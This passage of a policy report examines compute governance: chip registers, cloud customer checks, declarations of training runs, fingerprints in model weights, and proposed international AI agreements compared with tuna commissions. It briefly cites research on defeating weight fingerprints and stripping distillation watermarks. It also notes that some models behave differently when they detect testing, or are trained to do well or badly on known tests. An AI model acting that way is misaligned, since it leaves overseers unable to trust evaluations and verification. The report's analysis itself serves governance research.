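A register of owners does not identify the customers who rent chips. Cloud companies would have to record each customer's identity, owners and planned use. The US rule of November 2026 already makes suppliers and data centres check for Chinese ownership when computing power exceeds a certain amount. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill lawmakers want to pass, would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies renting chips abroad, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

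Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on a buyer's ownership as moderately effective. Software can search company filings for hidden links, but the search happens before the sale and does not show what the customer does afterwards. They give a lower rating to checks that compare a customer's stated purpose with its normal business. These might expose a property firm that orders thousands of AI chips, as the front company in the Florida smuggling case did on a smaller scale. But a front company that calls itself an AI start-up would pass.

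Someone other than the cloud company should review these checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose private auditors accredited by the US government, but no accreditation system exists yet. If the cloud company chose and paid the auditors, they would share its interest in keeping the customer.

Separate records also miss customers who split their rentals among providers. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers and stay below the US threshold of about 760 with each. It could not easily train one large model across all four, but it could use them to run a finished model or conduct separate experiments. Only a shared record that added up each customer's rentals would reveal the total, and competing providers would be reluctant to contribute to one.

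Customer checks are even weaker between rival governments, because a state that wanted to break an agreement would hardly use a cloud company that reported its customers. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such checks as unlikely to apply between rivals.

### Declaring large training runs

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must do so within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. They must also document the computation and energy they used. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

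An inspector could compare a declaration with the developer's chips:

*operations = chips × speed × share of that speed actually used × time*

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The run would take about 3 × 10^25 operations and, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about 32 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the developer declared only 10^25 operations, two-thirds of the operations would be unexplained.

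Electricity use shows that chips were busy but not what they were computing. They might have been answering users' questions, running experiments that failed, or running inefficient software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer could split one training run to look like several smaller ones. It concludes that a brief log of each job gives no strong guarantee, because someone could probably fake both the log and the matching chip measurements.

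For a stronger check, inspectors could keep a detailed record of the training and repeat parts of it to see whether they get the same result. They would need access to data and methods that developers guard closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an alternative: a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, counts the chip's operations. The paper recommends this design for checks between countries, and recommends the simpler counters already present on chips for regulating cooperative companies at home.

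None of this finds an undeclared data centre. International nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. A chip register would help, because a hidden data centre has to get its chips from somewhere.

### Fingerprints in model weights

The simplest identifier for a model is a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. It lets someone who downloads a published model confirm that nobody has altered it. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so it cannot identify a retrained copy.

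Developers can instead train a secret question and answer into the model as a fingerprint. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful, and the pairs persisted through further training on standard data. Some of the same researchers then tested what a thief trying to avoid identification could do. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that they completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A fingerprint that survives ordinary retraining may therefore not survive an attack.

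Investigators can also compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, examined all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. Such comparisons are good evidence in disputes over published models, but they require both sets of weights, and a company running a stolen model privately would not hand over its copy.

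Distillation leaves even less to compare, because the copying developer trains a new model on the original model's answers and never has its weights. The original developer can put a statistical pattern into those answers, and the new model may inherit that pattern. However, Pan and colleagues, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), found ways to remove the inherited pattern thoroughly.

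### Objections to tracked chips

China objected to tracking before any law required it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors", hidden means of outside access. Chinese officials fear that a chip that reports to an American server might also spy on its owner or stop working on command.

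Huizenga's text answers part of this, since it would not direct the secretary to require a "kill switch", any feature that reduces a chip's performance, or physical changes to the hardware. A reply to a landmark server also need not reveal anything about the owner's data. But Chinese buyers have to trust that the software does nothing else, and some American proposals go much further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses chips that depend on a signal, which their controllers would switch off if anyone diverted the chips. A government could reasonably reject such chips. Publishing the location software for buyers to inspect would help, though later updates could still change it.

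Privacy is a more manageable problem. Governments need to know which country a chip is in and who controls it, not what every customer is computing. A register could leave out gaming computers and other personal devices, and Huizenga's version covers only data centre chips. It also requires the secretary to clarify how the rules would apply in countries with strict data laws.

The security objection is stronger than the privacy one. A complete list of where the world's advanced chips are would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, and new software on each chip could give hackers another way in. Huizenga would require officials to study such weaknesses before strengthening the mechanisms. Storing only approximate locations, and keeping owners' names in a separate database, would reduce the damage from a leak.

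Cost is the weakest objection to location checks, at least on current estimates. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Spread over a million chips, the higher server figure is $12.50 per chip a year, for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. These estimates come from researchers who favour location checks, and they do not include audits or investigations.

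The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more staff. Ten people could process reports but could not inspect many data centres. The office expects one private-sector duty, to supply information on request, to cost companies less than $214 million a year. That figure leaves out conditions attached to export licences, which the office does not count as a mandate, so it does not cover the bill's full cost to industry.

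Documented toothfish sells for a higher price, and buyers might accept chip tracking more readily if it also brought some benefit. Huizenga's text asks officials to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Location checks could also help cloud customers confirm that a company is processing their data in the country where the law requires it.

### What could officials refuse?

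Japan could refuse bluefin with suspect papers because the fish had to pass through its customs. Chips pass through a similar checkpoint when they leave the manufacturer, and buyers usually come back for more. If a company could not account for its chips, the United States could make Nvidia stop selling to it, updating its software or honouring its warranties. Most companies cut off this way would be hurt within a few years, as their hardware became outdated.

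A register with location checks would not stop chips that had already been smuggled from being used. Undocumented tuna loses value because buyers will not take it, but a smuggled chip computes as well as a legal one. The register is therefore worth building mainly to expose dishonest resellers and cut off further deliveries to them. It should start from the manufacturer's production figures, and somebody other than the seller should verify later entries. It would not cover chips that China designs and makes itself, and would become less useful as those chips improved.

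Documents for model weights would mostly help people who want to follow the rules. Cloud companies and download sites could refuse files without a valid signature from the developer, which would help customers avoid tampered models. Fingerprints might help a developer win a lawsuit over an open copy. But someone who runs stolen weights on privately owned chips never has to show the file to anyone.

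## What would hold states to an international agreement on AI?

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how much compute a country may use or how capable an AI system its companies may build. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, some governments and companies have signed a declaration in Paris, and the UN Secretary-General wants a common framework within a year. None of these combines a limit with a review of whether governments keep to it. Researchers have designed stronger agreements, and the most promising would make access to chips depend on compliance, but it is unclear who could penalise the United States or China.

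### What governments have agreed so far

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. At a White House summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews.com.

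The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States had released its new rule on chips and rented compute three days earlier.

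Using the incident channel is like reporting a vessel on the high seas to its flag state. One government can tell the other about a problem but cannot make it act. The channel is still useful for accidents, which both governments want to contain.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A list the Dutch government published a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

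The first signatories of Macron's Paris Call did not include the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta were also not among the first to sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the results that are not sensitive. Developers also promise to have a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training. The declaration is much weaker on checking compliance. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration sets no shared risk limits,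 deadlines or penalties. Canada's version omits the word "verification" from the list of urgent priorities, though the French and Dutch versions include it.

#### The call for a UN framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and support for countries that need it to apply them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

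The largest obstacle is the United States, which opposed new international structures for governing AI at a Security Council meeting in September (Pandey, 2026, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*). China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, but it has not had to accept a specific limit or let inspectors into its data centres. US domestic policy is consistent with US diplomacy, since leading AI executives met Trump the same month and signed an agreement that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

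### Certifying countries

The most developed proposal for enforcing AI standards through trade is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization.
2. The organisation examines each country's laws and how well officials enforce them. It certifies the country as a whole and leaves the regulation of companies to national authorities.
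3. Members ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
4. Members also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

The agreement could require a country to apply both trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. This would discourage members from quietly trading with outsiders, since they would be risking their own trade.

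Trager and colleagues borrow from international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. The financial crime body, the Financial Action Task Force, reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with these countries as riskier. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. A country's other problems may explain some of the fall, but a published verdict can cost a country money even when no government fines it.

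The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can examine a tuna, but cannot tell from examining a car part whether an engineer used an uncertified country's AI to design it. As more companies use AI, the ban would cover either nearly everything a country makes or only the few products that somebody can prove were made using that AI.

Controls on chips are more practical because chips are physical objects with few makers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore bases its version of certification on them. An international agency would monitor national rules for advanced AI. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

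Macron has argued that companies or countries should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Agreement alone would be a weak condition, since Belize joined the Atlantic tuna commission and still received a European Union red card years later.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said this had to be a condition of the sale. A small state could write such a term into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. The term would limit harm from systems the state had bought, but would not stop an attacker abroad from using a different copy or model.

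### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more powerful general systems but keeps existing safe uses of AI.

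| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Grouping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

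The treaty's ceiling for training is a tenth of the level at which the European Union requires developers to notify officials, and DeepSeek's V3 model from 2024 already exceeded it. With a ceiling this low, the treaty would be more like closing a fishery than setting a quota.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Suppose somebody secretly trains a model on 16 H100s, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed:

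*16 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second*

*10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years*

At the same speed, the chips would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days. A group of chips too small for inspectors to monitor could therefore train a model in the middle category, but would need years to reach the banned category. Someone with several such groups could go faster by linking them, so inspectors would also have to look for connections between small sites.

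Better training methods would weaken these limits. If methods improve threefold a year, which is the low estimate, then after three years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The draft therefore bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better method with few chips or none. Inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers, but they would be policing ideas, and a broad ban would also stop useful and harmless work.

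Because the members would not trust one another, the draft relies on several kinds of evidence. Inspectors would track chips from the factory, monitor how data centres use them and visit suspicious sites at short notice. Governments could also use their intelligence services.

Treaty members would restrict outsiders' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and would encourage them to join. If any state, inside or outside the treaty, tried to build superintelligence, members could begin with economic restrictions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects or use military force against its hardware. No tuna commission has comparable powers over outsiders. The threat of sabotage or force might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

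The institute acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new AI methods could make it less effective.

### A group of chip suppliers

The countries that make advanced chips could cooperate without waiting for a global treaty. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own most advanced AI, sharing its benefits with other countries, and using export controls on chips and cloud computing to prevent outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments.

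The group could be small. It would need Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC; the Netherlands, home to the machine maker ASML; South Korea and the United States, whose companies make most of the specialised memory; and Japan, which supplies important materials and equipment. Like the Pacific islands that sell fishing days, these countries could attach conditions to something that everybody needs and few can supply.

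Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership of a formal body, but tuna commissions have found a way to include it. Taiwan takes part in the western Pacific commission as a "fishing entity", which lets it accept the rules without other members recognising it as a state. A chip group could create a similar category.

The closest precedent for a group of chip suppliers is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments founded after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear material and equipment, decide by consensus and apply the guidelines through their own laws. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, they exempted India from one of the main conditions, although India had not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A chip group could likewise make exceptions for a powerful member's friends.

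The costs would also fall unevenly. If members refuse to sell to China, the Netherlands and South Korea lose customers, while American AI companies benefit from less competition. A supplier that loses sales for another member's benefit has a reason to interpret the rules loosely. O'Keefe's promise to share benefits is aimed mainly at countries outside the group, but members may need to share them with each other too.

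### Narrower agreements

At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate advanced AI and verify what others are doing, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

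A narrow ban is easier to sign, but it still needs checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Adding AI to the list of forbidden methods would make little difference without Amodei's second proposal.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests a treaty that is stricter than a narrow ban but looser than a general halt. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A government might accept this more readily than a fixed ceiling, because its companies could continue development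 as long as they passed the audits. Pausing development would be hardest when an institute fails a model that its own government considers vital.

### How do the designs compare with the tuna commissions?

The record of tuna commissions suggests seven tests for an international agreement on AI. The Paris Call and the US-China dialogue fail nearly all of them, which is unsurprising for arrangements only a few weeks or months old. As written, the more ambitious designs pass more of the tests.

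| Test from fisheries | Certifying countries | Draft treaty on superintelligence | Group of chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear national shares or duties | Yes, one standard for all | Yes, one ceiling for all | Partly, if members agree on export conditions |
| Checks that do not rely on self-reporting | Partly | Yes | Partly, up to delivery |
| No opting out by objection | Yes | Yes, but members can withdraw | No, if guidelines are voluntary |
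| Published non-compliance | Yes, through certificates | Partly, because much evidence is secret | Unlikely |
| Penalties for countries | Yes | Yes | For buyers, but hardly for suppliers |
| Clear terms for new members | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A reason to join | Chips and markets | Chips, and protection from a shared danger | Influence over exports |

#### Shares and duties

Atlantic yellowfin catches exceed the total limit every year, and the commission cannot say which government is responsible. A ceiling on each training run avoids this problem, because any run above it is a breach by one developer in one country. Governments would also not have to negotiate shares of a total, which has been the hardest negotiation in most tuna fisheries. The same applies to a common certification standard.

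The disadvantage is that neither rule limits the total. A country could run a thousand models just below the ceiling, much as a fleet can add boats when a commission restricts only their size. This matters mainly if the danger comes from the number of models at work rather than from a single very capable one. A chip group that tried to control the total would have to decide how many chips each buyer gets, as the US government did on its own in a January 2025 rule that was never enforced.

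#### Independent checks

The draft treaty does best here, because inspectors would follow chips from the factory and examine how data centres use them. Certification would be weaker if certifiers mainly read laws and interviewed officials, because rules on paper may have little effect, as with Honduras's vessel registry. Certifiers would need to pick data centres at random and visit them.

A supplier group would have reliable production figures, which come from someone other than the buyer, but it would know less and less about the hardware after the first sale. It could make serial numbers, location checks and inspections a condition of later deliveries.

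#### Objections and withdrawal

A member of the Indian Ocean tuna commission can vote for a rule and then opt out of it without leaving the commission. Certification addresses this because a country that rejects a standard loses its certificate and the trade that depends on it. The draft treaty does not let a country exceed the training limit while remaining a member. A member could withdraw, but it would then face the restrictions that apply to non-members.

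The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that governments sometimes accept binding votes. Its members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries. An AI agreement could use the same method to lower a compute threshold, requiring separate majorities of countries with large AI industries and countries without them.

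#### Publishing breaches

A certificate is public by nature, so banks, companies and other governments can act on its loss. Publicizing violations of the draft treaty would be harder, because the evidence would include military intelligence and companies' secrets. Its inspectors could publish the verdict and the rule that a country broke but keep the details confidential. The southern bluefin commission already publishes each member's failures this way.

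Supplier groups tend to be more secretive. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse an export, so that a buyer cannot try the next supplier, but they do not generally publish the refusals. Sharing refusals privately helps stop diversion but does little to embarrass a government.

#### Penalties for countries

Penalties on a vessel often failed because the owner could replace it, and a front company that buys chips is even easier to replace. All three designs can pressure the government that tolerates such companies. They share the main drawback of the European Union's red cards: honest businesses in the country lose access too. Members could reduce the harm by continuing to sell to hospitals, universities and firms that agree to direct inspection.

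Suppliers are harder to penalise. If the Netherlands sold a machine in breach of the group's guidelines, the other members would have to threaten a country whose equipment they need.

#### New members and reasons to join

A country that accepts a common AI standard takes nothing from existing members, so its entry should cause fewer disputes than entry to a tuna commission, where newcomers want fish that members would otherwise catch. The terms of entry still need to cover what a country did before joining. A country that expects strict limits has a reason to buy as many chips as possible first, just as fleets catch more when they expect quotas based on past catches. The agreement could require newcomers to declare all their large data centres and open them to inspection, regardless of when they bought the chips.

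The Montreal Protocol is again the best evidence on how to attract members. It banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty and set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. Every UN member state has joined. But industry had found substitutes at a tolerable cost, and no country thought ozone-damaging chemicals would decide a war.

Access to compute might serve the same purpose as that fund for countries without an AI industry. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Members could offer access to these pools to countries that accept inspections. At about $40,000 a chip, a pool of 10,000 chips would cost about $400 million before electricity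 and staff, which is small compared with what the leading companies spend on data centres.

Certification tied to chip supply meets more of the seven tests than any other design, because suppliers provide the leverage and certifiers decide when to use it. It would still need the draft treaty's stronger inspections to meet the test that southern bluefin fleets evaded for more than a decade.

### Can military rivals agree?

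Many people in both countries see advanced AI as a source of military power, so each government may fear that the other will cheat or gain more from a limit. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal, which makes it easier to accept. But the same chips and models can do both civilian and military work, so a country could move a forbidden project to a military site and refuse to let certifiers in.

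China also suspects the motives behind safety talks. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The new chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which will not have reduced this suspicion. Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic dispute, but that would be difficult for any agreement that relies on chips for enforcement.

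Rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Thorbecke similarly wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. Both arguments support incident reports, shared testing methods and rules against helping terrorists. They give less support to a capability ceiling, which requires the leading country to slow down.

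The Cold War offers some encouragement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and neither country's economy depended on them.

### Who could penalise the United States or China?

The tuna commissions have mostly punished countries that were small or willing to accept the penalty. Belize and Honduras lost their export markets, while France and Italy kept theirs despite serious unreported catches. Japan accepted a large quota cut after agreeing to an investigation. Similarly, the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted the country, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

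A certifying body would face the same pressure if the United States failed a review. Few countries would stop buying American software, and the United States could cut off chips to any that did. China has less control over chips, but it processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it could restrict exports of them.

One reply is that the United States and China could enforce an agreement against each other. If the United States exceeded a limit, China would stop observing it too, and that prospect might be enough to make the United States comply. This works better with two leading powers than with twenty, because each knows that its own breach would end the agreement. It also depends on quick detection, because a country that hid a breach for a year might gain a lead before its rival could respond.

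*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher form of mutual enforcement. It predicts that rivals will sabotage a state that bids for AI dominance, beginning with cyberattacks and possibly extending to strikes on data centres. The threat might make both sides more willing to negotiate limits. But a government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project, and AI companies already spread their work over many sites, which makes sabotage less reliable. Penalties that restrict access to chips and trade are safer, even if they deter less.

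### Can an agreement keep up with AI?

Tuna commissions meet once a year, and the Atlantic commission's measures take effect six months after it notifies governments. If researchers discover a new danger the day after a meeting, members may need about 18 months to put a binding rule in place. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has been growing fivefold a year, so in that time it would grow about elevenfold. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so anyone might be able to download an equivalent of the dangerous model more than a year before the rule applied.

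Governments can shorten this delay by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a response, as southern bluefin members did with their catch formula. An AI agreement could require a pause when a specified test shows that a model can help make biological weapons. A technical body could update the tests every month, and governments could still overrule it by a large majority.

AI has no agreed measure comparable to the abundance of a fish stock. Developers can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A trigger in an AI agreement should therefore rest on several kinds of evidence and include a provision for exceptional circumstances, as the bluefin formula does. In the meantime, the US and Chinese governments could use their incident channel for urgent warnings, if they decide what counts as an incident.

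### Would a limit freeze today's shares?

Only about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Allocating compute by past use would make this division permanent. India or Brazil could object, as Indonesia has over southern bluefin tuna, and they would have a stronger case because AI may affect their whole economies. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) says that people should take Anthropic's safety warnings seriously but should not let them become cover for entrenching US labs.

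A common ceiling would favour countries whose companies trained large models before it took effect, unless they had to share access to those models or stop using them. It would therefore be less fair than it looks, even though it applies to every country. Most countries have also had little say so far. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on governing AI, in July 2026, had never joined an international discussion of the subject before.

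The distribution of AI capacity is easier to change while the total is growing. Suppose the world's capacity rises from 100 units to 260 in a year, about the recent rate. If a third of the 160 new units went to countries other than the United States and China, those countries' combined share would rise from 18 percent to about 27 percent, and no country would have to give up any chips. Atlantic bluefin members made room for four newcomers in a similar way in 2025, when the total catch limit was rising.

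But companies buy most of these chips, so governments would have to persuade or pay them to build elsewhere. A treaty that stopped growth would also remove this option, and members would then have to take capacity from somebody or defend the existing shares. Settling the shares would be easier before the limit took effect, while there were still new chips to offer.
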